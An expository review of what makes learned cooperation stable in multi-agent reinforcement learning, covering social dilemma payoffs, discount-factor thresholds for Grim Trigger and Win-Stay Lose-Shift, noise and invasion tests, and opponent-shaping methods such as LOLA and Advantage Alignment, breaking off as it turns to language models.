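# What makes learned cooperation stable in multi-agent training

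## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the meaning of stable cooperation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents in a shared environment, where each agent changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. Much of the research concerns social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Agents in these games sometimes learn to cooperate, and sometimes stop cooperating as the same training continues. The outcome depends largely on settings that a designer can choose, such as how much weight future rewards get, which agents receive the rewards, and whether an agent's partners are also learning.

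Stable cooperation matters more as developers deploy AI systems that interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven factors that can make such systems fail, including selection pressures and destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. It also points out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

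### The games

The donation game is the simplest social dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b, with b greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

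Defecting pays exactly 1 more in either column, yet two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing.

The prisoner's dilemma is the more general game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, substantially revised 2025) defines it by the payoff ordering T > R > P > S, where the letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. The numbers below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas.

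| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 1 |

This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff. Not every prisoner's dilemma reduces to a donation game in this way. In a donation game, a player gains c by defecting, whatever the partner does. In other prisoner's dilemmas, defecting also always gives a gain, but its size depends on the partner's move.

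In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which either player would do worse by changing their choice alone. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash replied that this result did not undermine the prediction for a single round, and he distinguished games with a known last round from games that go on indefinitely.

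The public goods game extends the dilemma to k players. Each contributor pays c, the game multiplies the pot by a factor r, and everyone takes an equal share, contributor or not. Since r lies between 1 and k, a contributor gets back only part of its own contribution, while the group as a whole gains. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player in effect holds one point and may contribute it, with r = 1.5:

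| | No other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Keep | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

### How agents learn from reward

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives the standard formula, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Only the present reward counts when γ is 0, while at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

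Most studies in this literature use algorithms from two families, Q-learning and policy gradients. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated return for every pair of observation and action. After each step, it moves the relevant entry slightly towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest entry for the next observation. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. A policy-gradient agent adjusts its policy directly, in the direction that raises expected return. Actor–critic methods combine the two by using value estimates to guide changes in the policy.

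Most agents in this field are independent learners. The algorithm updates each agent using only that agent's own reward, and it treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment although they are learning too. Each agent's learning therefore changes what the others learn, which in turn changes what it learns next.

At the start of each turn of the training loop, the procedure supplies partners, which may be fellow learners, frozen agents or copies of the agent itself. The agent might observe its partner's last move, its partner's reputation or nothing useful. Everyone acts, and each agent receives a reward based on either its own payoff alone or a figure that includes its teammates' payoffs. The discount factor and episode length determine how far ahead rewards count. An update rule then changes the agent's policy based on the resulting return, with an amount of noise that depends on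 the learning rate and the number of games in each batch. Some procedures also replace low-scoring agents, or whole groups, with copies of better ones. The next turn then begins with different partners.

The replicator equation is a common copying rule in which a type's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that reinforcement learning follows equations of nearly the same form, with one agent's action probabilities in place of population shares. But the two processes can lead to different outcomes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that an isolated pair of gradient learners ends in mutual defection, whereas larger populations of these learners can move to cooperation. A population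 that imitates successful members, choosing among always defecting, always cooperating and returning the partner's last move, never settles into cooperation.

### Why independent learners stop cooperating

Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, played once. One agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability p′. The agent pays 1 with probability p and receives 3 with probability p′, so its expected payoff is

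3p′ − p.

A learner that cooperates with probability p, and whose partner cooperates with probability p′, earns 3p′ − p. The derivative with respect to p is −1 whatever the value of p′, so a gradient learner lowers p whether or not its partner cooperates. The partner earns 3p − p′ and lowers p′ for the same reason. If both start at 0.9, they earn 1.8 each, then lower their probabilities until both earn nothing. The joint payoff, 2p + 2p′, rises with either probability, but neither learner's gradient includes its effect on the other's payoff.

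In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) work this out for whole populations. Their agents use a softmax policy, the usual way of turning adjustable parameters into probabilities. With two rounds per episode, an agent's probability of cooperating, x, changes on average at the rate −4αcx²(1 − x)², where α is the learning rate. This rate is negative for every x between 0 and 1, and they prove that under these average dynamics the population converges to pure defection. Keeping the same partner does not prevent this, because each agent has a single probability of cooperating and cannot respond to its partner's last move.

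Under this formula, the decline is more than 600 times slower at x = 0.99 than at x = 0.5. A population that starts near full cooperation may therefore look stable throughout a short training run even though cooperation is slowly declining.

Q-learners also end up defecting, with one exception. Geng and colleagues calculate that the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is −c at every exploration rate, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which the learners have a clear preference. But two Q-learners with identical, optimistic starting estimates can stay near the point where they value both actions equally, and cooperate most of the time. This requires an exploration rate below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 42% when b = 3 and c = 1. The learners rarely test defection while both are cooperating, and its estimated value drops quickly whenever both switch to it. Defection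 remains the better action throughout, so this is arguably not learned cooperation.

Language models also defect without any training in the game. Tewolde and colleagues gave six models four one-shot dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Five of them defected almost always, while GPT-4o from 2024 cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation, the average payoff was 0.07, and it fell to 0.02 after a thousand steps of replicator dynamics, which favoured the higher scorers. The models may behave differently when they aren't told to be selfish.

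### Three tests of stability

Researchers use "stable" for at least three properties, and cooperation can have one without the others. The first is that the learning rule restores cooperation after a small disturbance. The second is that cooperation survives continual noise. The third is that it withstands invasion by a selfish newcomer or a change in the reward.

**Recovery.** The test is to shift the agents' estimates or policies slightly, keep the learning rule and the rewards as they were, and see whether training brings the cooperation back. Geng and colleagues give a general criterion. Let a profile g prescribe one action for every agent at every observation. For agent i at observation o, let Qᵢ(o, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a now and following g afterwards, while everyone else follows g. The profile is stable if

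Qᵢ(o, gᵢ(o)) > Qᵢ(o, a)

for every agent, every observation and every alternative action a. In words, each prescribed action must be strictly the best one for the agent that takes it.

The proof depends on the inequality being strict. Suppose a disturbance shifts every value estimate by less than half the smallest gap between a prescribed action and its best alternative. Every agent still ranks its prescribed action first, so behaviour stays the same. Each agent therefore faces a fixed environment, and ordinary Q-learning returns the estimates to their correct values. For actor–critic learners, the probability of a wrong action shrinks at a rate proportional to its gap. If any gap is negative, the Q-learning dynamics have no equilibrium in which every agent ranks its prescribed action strictly first.

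The criterion also covers observations that are rare in cooperative play, such as the round after a betrayal. A strategy fails the criterion if it includes a threat that the agent would do better not to carry out. Unconditional cooperation also fails in the repeated donation game, because the partner never reacts and the agent loses c each time it cooperates. Whether conditional strategies pass depends on the discount factor, among other settings.

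This result is local and does not show that learning will ever reach the profile. Always defecting passes the same test in the repeated donation game, so a cooperative profile and a defecting one can both be stable, and the starting point may determine which one the agents reach. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained policy-gradient agents that remembered one round, in games lasting twenty rounds on average. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the payoffs made it the dominant action, and then the game was no longer a dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) likewise describes the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game as notoriously hard to reach by self-interested reward maximisation. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, however, Q-learners that began by defecting did reach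 cooperative profiles.

Those escapes from defection show why the effect of noise needs separate testing. The recovery proof describes average behaviour at small learning rates, whereas real training uses finite batches and random actions. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studies one-shot games played with "follow the regularized leader", a broad family of learning rules in which players favour the actions that have paid best so far. It proves that learners reliably return to an equilibrium if and only if it is strict. If they start close enough to a strict equilibrium, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, even when they see only their own noisy payoffs. In the one-shot donation game, the strict equilibrium is mutual defection, so learners reliably return to defection rather than cooperation.

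The theorem assumes that learning steps shrink fast enough to limit the accumulated noise. With a constant learning rate, the noise persists and can eventually move agents out of a profile that passes the recovery test. It moved the Q-learners of Geng and colleagues out of defection, and in principle it could also move agents out of cooperation. Exploration can also change which profiles pass the test. For example, under the formula from Geng and colleagues, with b = 3, c = 1 and 1% exploration, grim trigger (cooperating until the first defection and never again) fails once the discount factor exceeds about 0.995.

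**Invasion.** In biology, a population plays an evolutionarily stable strategy if rare mutants cannot spread in it. This test compares the overall payoffs of whole strategies. In the two-player repeated game, passing the recovery test also gives some protection against invasion, because a lone newcomer with the same reward and discount factor cannot earn a higher return against partners that pass the test than by behaving as they do.

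The protection can easily be lost if newcomers arrive in sufficient numbers to meet one another, if they weigh the future differently, or if the copying rule favors them. Suppose the residents play grim trigger for ten rounds, again with b = 3 and c = 1, and a newcomer always defects. The newcomer earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that, while its partner finishes on −1. Two residents who meet earn 20 each. Copying the highest earners in the population therefore eliminates the newcomer's strategy, but copying the winner of each pair spreads it.

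*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a working definition in which a trained agent is robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. A direct way to look for weaknesses is to freeze an agent and train a new one against it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), the frozen agent could still adapt to its opponent within an episode, which it had learned to do by training against a pool of simple strategies. The new agent learned to extort it, using that adaptability to force cooperation on unfair terms. This shows that an agent's ability to adapt to its opponents can make it exploitable, but not that a stable cooperative population would be exploited in the same way, because the frozen agent did not come from one.

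A changed reward can undermine cooperation even if no new agent joins. If later training scores the same agents on single rounds, their returns no longer include future rounds. Each act of cooperation then lowers the agent's return by 1 with no later benefit, and the gradient is −1 again.

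## How far ahead agents are rewarded

When two agents play the donation game once, an agent that cooperates loses c and only its partner benefits. If they play again, the partner may cooperate in return, which gives the first agent a benefit of b one round later, discounted by γ. Cooperation can therefore become the better action even for an agent that learns only from its own payoff, provided that partners react to each other and γ is high enough.

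The required discount factor γ depends on how the partner reacts. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied agents that remember only the previous round. Such an agent chooses one move for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, so there are sixteen deterministic strategies. They checked whether each strategy is the best response to a partner who also plays it. Only three strategies pass this test for a range of γ values: always defecting, Grim Trigger, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but not Tit-for-Tat, the best-known cooperative strategy.

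| Previous round | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Only the agent defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

### Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

Suppose that both agents play Grim Trigger and have cooperated so far. An agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns b now and nothing afterwards, because its partner never cooperates again. Cooperating is better if

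(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives b − c > b − γb, and therefore

γ > c/b.

After a defection, the partner will defect whatever the agent does, so cooperating would only reduce the agent's payoff by c. Defecting, as Grim Trigger prescribes, is therefore better at any γ.

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift punishes for just one round. If an agent defects after mutual cooperation, it earns b. Both agents defect in the next round and earn nothing, and then both return to cooperation. The defector's return is b + γ²(b − c)/(1 − γ), so cooperating is better if

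(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b + γ²(b − c)/(1 − γ).

Moving the last term to the left and dividing out 1 − γ leaves (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, or

γ > c/(b − c).

The defector saves c now but loses the next round of mutual cooperation, worth γ(b − c). The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when the strategy also prescribes cooperation.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Grim Trigger sustains cooperation when γ is above 1/3, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does so when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.4, a player against Grim Trigger gets 3.33 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, cooperating still yields 3.33, but defecting yields 3.53 because cooperation resumes soon afterward.

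With b = 2 and c = 1, Grim Trigger needs a γ above 1/2, while Win-Stay, Lose-Shift has a threshold of 1, which no discount factor below 1 can meet. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses only γ in the single round of punishment that follows. The more forgiving strategy therefore needs b to be more than twice c.

Geng and colleagues derive both thresholds from the recovery criterion, so the thresholds apply to Q-learning and actor–critic agents that rarely explore. For prisoner's dilemmas that aren't donation games, Usui and Ueda give the thresholds as (T − R)/(T − P) for Grim Trigger and (T − R)/(R − P) for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In either case, the same two agents must keep playing each other, because if partners change, an agent may punish a partner that didn't defect.

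### Why Tit-for-Tat does not last

An agent playing Tit-for-Tat copies its partner's last move. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses c immediately and gains b one round later, whatever happened before. The partner therefore does best to always cooperate if the discounted benefit γb is greater than c, even when Tit-for-Tat would retaliate, and to always defect if γb is less than c. Neither response is Tit-for-Tat, so a learner whose partner plays Tit-for-Tat drifts away from that strategy.

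With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and gets back 2.7 after discounting, so a learner drifts towards unconditional cooperation. But once an agent cooperates unconditionally, its partner can gain 1 per round by defecting, and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. This drift may be slow, since agents that cooperate almost all the time rarely practise responding to a defection.

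Tit-for-Tat can still help a population move away from defection. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that learn which of a hundred strategies to use, rather than individual moves, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each strategy's reward was its long-run average payoff against the current population. The agents moved from near-constant defection to Tit-for-Tat, and then to a more generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that, the cooperation rate stayed close to 1 even though the most common strategy kept changing, in a cycle that included unconditional cooperation.

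### What mistakes do to each strategy

An agent that explores 1% of the time makes the wrong move in one round out of 200, because half of its random choices happen to be right. Two agents playing Grim Trigger therefore cooperate for about 100 rounds before one of them defects by accident. Both then defect until they cooperate by mistake in the same round, which takes 40,000 rounds on average. Two agents playing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift resume cooperation two rounds after an accident, and both cooperate in about 98% of rounds. So Grim Trigger can pass the recovery test even though the agents playing it almost never cooperate.

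Mistakes also cause Grim Trigger to fail at very high discount factors. After a defection, an agent could keep cooperating in the hope that its partner cooperates by mistake. Each attempt lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1 and has a 0.5% chance of restoring mutual cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues' equations imply that restored cooperation is worth about 132, so an attempt gains 0.65 on average after discounting, which is less than the 1 given up. At γ = 0.999, restored cooperation is worth about 329 and the average gain is 1.64, so the agent does better by cooperating after a defection, even though Grim Trigger prescribes defecting.

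A larger γ is therefore not always better for a given strategy. This failure can occur only when b is more than about 2c, which is also the range where Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can be stable. The same 1% exploration rate raises the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in this game only from 0.5 to 0.513.

A partner's mistakes give a learner experience it would otherwise lack. In one simulation by Usui and Ueda, a Q-learner played against a fixed Grim Trigger partner, which cooperates until the other player defects and then keeps defecting. The learner's discount factor γ was 0.2, and cooperation was optimal only above 0.4, so it should have learned to always defect. It learned Grim Trigger instead. It could defect against a cooperating partner only once per game, so its estimate of that action's value barely changed. When the partner made mistakes in 1% of its moves, the learner had more chances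 to try defection and learned to always defect. Cooperation in a simulation without such mistakes may therefore result from too little experience with defection.

### A shared resource in place of memory

Agents do not have to remember one another's actions if those actions affect a shared resource. Geng and colleagues study a donation game with a productive state A and a degraded state B. Cooperating costs c in both states, but the benefit is b_A in A and a smaller b_B in B. Mutual cooperation leads to A in the next round, and any defection leads to B. Each agent sees only the current state.

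Two cooperative patterns can be stable here. Agents may cooperate in A and defect in B, which works like Grim Trigger because one defection ends cooperation. Defecting in A earns b_A once, while cooperating earns b_A − c in every round, so this pattern requires

γ > c/b_A.

Agents may also cooperate in both states. A single defection then saves c now and puts the next round in B, where the defector receives b_B instead of b_A. Everyone keeps cooperating, so the resource recovers a round later. The condition is

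γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the thresholds are 1/5 and 1/3. In simulations with these payoffs and γ = 0.999, agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states after starting out defecting. Cooperating only in state A is as vulnerable to exploration as Grim Trigger.

Unconditional cooperation can be stable here, unlike in the ordinary repeated donation game, because damage to the resource deters defection in place of retaliation. But the difference between the two states has to be large enough. If b_B were 4.5 in this example, the threshold would be 2, which no γ could meet.

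The same principle works less well in larger groups. An example is a public goods game with k players, where the pot is multiplied by r_A in the good state and by r_B in the degraded one, with k > r_A > r_B > 1. The good state degrades with a probability equal to the share of players who defect. Recovery requires everyone to cooperate.

Suppose that everyone cooperates in both states. A player who defects in the good state saves c and gives up its own share of the contribution, for a net gain of c(1 − r_A/k). The defection also adds 1/k to the probability that the next round is degraded, which would cost the player c(r_A − r_B). Cooperating is better if γ(r_A − r_B)/k is greater than 1 − r_A/k, or

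r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) > k.

The players must also prefer to cooperate in the degraded state. A single defector there always prevents recovery, so it loses γc(r_A − r_B) and gains less than c. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperation in the degraded state is therefore secure for any group size. Geng and colleagues attach this inequality to the formula as a side condition. If it does not hold, k must also be less than r_B/(1 − γ(r_A − r_B)).

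With r_A = 2.5, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.9, the side condition holds, since 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. The limit on group size is 2.5 + 1.17 = 3.67, so groups of three can sustain full cooperation and groups of four cannot. Raising γ wouldn't help a group of four, because the limit stays below 3.8 even as γ approaches 1. The side condition matters at lower values of γ. At γ = 0.4, the main formula gives 3.02, which would allow groups of three, but the additional limit of 2.5 rules them out.

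Players who cooperate only in the good state can form much larger groups. With the same numbers, their limit is k < 16, because a collapse is permanent and so does great harm. But if each player explores 1% of the time, the good state lasts only about 200 rounds on average. After a collapse, a group of fifteen would need fifteen simultaneous mistakes to recover.

Geng and colleagues simulated 105 agents with r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and a discount factor of γ = 0.999. With these values, full cooperation has a group-size limit of 4.4. Agents in groups of three learned to cooperate in both states, and cooperation became less common as groups grew.

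### Whether learning gets there

A sufficiently high γ makes a cooperative equilibrium possible, but always defecting remains an equilibrium of the repeated donation game at every γ. What agents learn also depends on their partner. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained several kinds of Q-learners against a fixed Tit-for-Tat player or another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat but had difficulty against another learner. Agents did best when they had longer histories to work with, explored for longer, and stored their estimates in a table instead of a recurrent neural network.

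Sandholm and Crites attribute these difficulties partly to the partner's adaptation, which keeps changing the environment. Unlike Tit-for-Tat, the partner also had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. The threshold derivations above hold the partner's strategy fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct only for frozen partners. The derivations do not describe what happens while both agents are still changing. Independent learners have often ended up defecting in repeated games where cooperation was possible, and reward training has also made language models greedy in such games.

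*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning can also lead from defection to cooperation. The two players share one table of estimates, so they always change strategy together. They start by defecting, but with an optimistic estimate of what cooperation would bring. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual defection until cooperating looks better. The players then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls, until they stop defecting after mutual cooperation and have reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

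The proof requires the starting estimates to lie within certain ranges. With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.6 and no exploration, the initial estimate for cooperating must be between 1.875 and 5 after mutual cooperation, and between 0 and 1.875 after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore a little, provided the learning rate is small enough, and observe similar behaviour in Q-learners that use neural networks. The proof shows that self-interested updates can move agents away from defection without a shared reward, but it doesn't cover two separate learners, which may change strategy at different times.

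Geng and colleagues also simulated the repeated donation game, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Agents that started by defecting learned to play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. At the final exploration rate of 1%, Grim Trigger would have been unstable for any γ above about 0.985, which helps explain why they learned the more forgiving strategy. Without exploration, the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was only 0.25, far below the γ used, so the simulation gives little evidence about how reliably agents learn to cooperate when γ is only slightly above the threshold.

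Other simulations also find more cooperation at higher discount factors (γ). *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports a pronounced increase among Q-learners whose reputations affect their rewards or choices. But with γ fixed at 0.9, raising the learning rate took the same system from high cooperation to full defection. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which clusters of cooperators grew with γ until everyone cooperated. The review also reports moderate cooperation among short-sighted agents that learn from history, so the thresholds for two-player games do not apply to every population model.

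The update rule can affect which equilibrium agents reach without changing which equilibria exist. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that estimate values over a batch of games and then move only part of the way towards the new estimates. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both Grim Trigger and always defecting are equilibria, smaller steps make one of them more likely and the other less likely. Which one becomes more likely depends on the relative sizes of the differences in value between cooperating and defecting, so slower updating does not always reduce defection.

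### Short episodes and known last rounds

Agents can be rewarded over a much shorter horizon than the γ in the training configuration suggests, because games may end early. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, a benefit one round later is weighted by γδ. For example, if γ is 0.99 but games end at random after two rounds on average, δ is 0.5 and the effective discount factor is 0.495. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is high enough for Grim Trigger to sustain cooperation but just too low for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

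A known last round is worse for cooperation. An agent's action in that round can't affect later payoffs, so the agent gains c by defecting. Since both agents will defect in the last round regardless of what happened before, cooperating in the second-to-last round brings no later benefit either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. No value of γ prevents this. Bertrand and colleagues therefore treat endless play, or an equivalent game with a random end, as essential for cooperative equilibria.

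Agents can act on this reasoning only if they can tell which round they are in. Suppose a policy-gradient learner plays a Grim Trigger partner in games of fixed length, without discounting, and cannot tell one round from another. With b = 3 and c = 1, defecting in the last round gains the learner 1, but defecting one round earlier loses it 1, and two rounds earlier loses it 3. A small increase in its probability of defecting after mutual cooperation applies to every round. The gain and loss cancel out in a two-round game, and the losses outweigh the gain in any longer game, so the learner does better by cooperating. A longer memory, or a transcript of the whole game in a language model's input, could remove this protection by letting the agent count rounds.

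Developers often cut episodes short to save computation. If the code treats the cut as the end of the game, a Q-learning update leaves out the estimated value of the next observation, and the agent learns that its last action has no future consequences. If the code keeps that value, the agent can still learn from the expected value of later rounds that it did not play in that episode.

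## Training against partners who also learn

An independent learner treats its partner as fixed, so its update leaves out how its actions affect what the partner learns. An agent that reciprocates cooperation makes cooperating worthwhile for its partner, so the partner's next update makes it cooperate more often. The agent benefits from that change, but its own gradient gives it no credit for causing it. Opponent shaping adds this missing credit, and the "opponent" can be a partner in a game where both can gain.

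### The missing part of the gradient

Take a simplified repeated donation game. The agent cooperates with probability x after its partner cooperated and with probability y after its partner defected. The partner cooperates with probability q whatever happened before. Over a long game the agent therefore cooperates at the rate qx + (1 − q)y, and the average payoffs per round are

agent: bq − c[qx + (1 − q)y]

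partner: b[qx + (1 − q)y] − cq.

If the agent treats q as fixed, its gradient is −cq for x and −c(1 − q) for y. The agent lowers both, because each act of cooperation costs it c. The partner's gradient is b(x − y) − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the partner learns to cooperate more if x exceeds y by more than 1/3, and less if the gap is smaller. Once the agent has lowered x and y to zero, the partner's gradient is −c, so the partner learns to defect too.

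A shaping agent instead assumes that its partner is about to take a gradient step of size η, and calculates how x and y affect that step. Each unit of x adds ηb to the step, and each unit of q raises the agent's payoff by b − c(x − y). This adds ηb[b − c(x − y)] to the gradient for x and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for y. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, the gradient for x becomes 9η − 0.5, which is positive when η is above 1/18, while the gradient for y becomes −9η − 0.5. The agent learns to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, purely to raise its own payoff.

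In the one-shot donation game, the extra term is zero because the partner's gradient is −c whatever the agent does. Shaping works only where the agent's policy can change the partner's incentives.

The outcome can also be unfair, because the agent needs to return only slightly more than a third of its partner's cooperation to keep the partner cooperating. With η = 2/15, learning settles at q = 1, x = 0.5 and y = 0. The partner then always cooperates and earns 0.5 per round, while the agent cooperates half the time and earns 2.5. This is extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the agent most of the gain. If η is above 1/6, x rises to 1 instead and both earn 2.

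### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Write θ¹ and θ² for the adjustable parameters of the two policies, and V¹ and V² for the agents' expected returns. An independent learner climbs V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent climbs V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the step that an independent learner in the partner's position would take next. To a first approximation, the agent follows

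∂V¹/∂θ¹ + η (∂V¹/∂θ²)(∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²).

The last factor measures how the agent's policy changes the partner's gradient, and the factor before it measures how much a change in the partner helps or hurts the agent.

In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of independent learners −1.98. Most of the LOLA agents had learned Tit-for-Tat, which surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When one agent of each type played together, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the independent learner −1.54, both better than under mutual defection.

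Shaping may also help agents keep cooperating once they have started. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), players could respond to a simulation of each other's move. Independent learners and LOLA learners both started close to a cooperative policy. Cooperation between the independent learners began to decline after a few hundred updates, but it held between the LOLA learners for all 1,000.

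A LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, or an estimate of them. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents with full access to those parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate the partner's policy. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models. The learning step that LOLA assumes its partner will take is wrong unless the partner is an independent learner. When two LOLA agents train together, each assumes it can shape the other without being shaped itself, which *COLA* (2022) describes as arrogant behaviour.

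Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that this mistaken assumption matters more the further ahead LOLA looks. Two LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few steps ahead, but when they look many steps ahead, both end up with low payoffs because they try to extort each other, not because they defect unconditionally. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained an independent learner against it, the frozen agent extorted the learner.

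### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner with much less computation. They assume that the partner's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the return it expects from that action. The agent can then influence the partner by changing those expected returns, without simulating the partner's learning update.

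The method uses advantages. An agent's advantage in a round, A, is how much better the players' moves turned out for it than it expected beforehand, including the effect on later rounds. An ordinary policy-gradient agent makes a move more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A¹(t). Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

A¹(t) + β γ A²(t) [γA¹(t − 1) + γ²A¹(t − 2) + …].

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. A²(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, which is high when the agent's move helped the partner. The constant β scales the whole term. The term favours moves that help the partner if the agent has done well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has done badly, because how the agent treats the partner afterwards makes the partner's earlier moves more or less attractive.

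The formula produces reciprocity even in a very simple case. Suppose two agents have so far cooperated at random half the time, with b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and are now in their second round. Cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner, so the ordinary update always discourages it. The new update depends on the first round:

| First round | Agent's advantage in that round | Average credit for cooperating now |
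|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.7 |
| Only the agent defected | +2 | +1.9 |
| Only the partner defected | −2 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.7 |

The agent learns to cooperate exactly when its partner cooperated in the previous round, which is Tit-for-Tat. Duque and colleagues trained small networks in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and got a policy close to Tit-for-Tat. They also proved that LOLA's update contains the same kind of product of advantages.

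They also prove that the added term is zero whenever the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't disturb a cooperative equilibrium. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term is zero there too. The method therefore depends on agents still varying their behaviour when training starts.

With more than two agents, the formula adds up the terms for all the partners (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). Duque and colleagues tested their method, Advantage Alignment, in a seven-player game where apples stop regrowing if the players eat too many. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish reference agent scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94. However, the 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score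 lower. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them with their own, and left out Advantage Alignment because it failed their checks.

### Shaping with language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Their baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the average of similar attempts. Each attempt was a ten-round game, and the comparison games had the same random events, so that differences in score came from the players' choices.

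They used three two-player games:

- A repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game.
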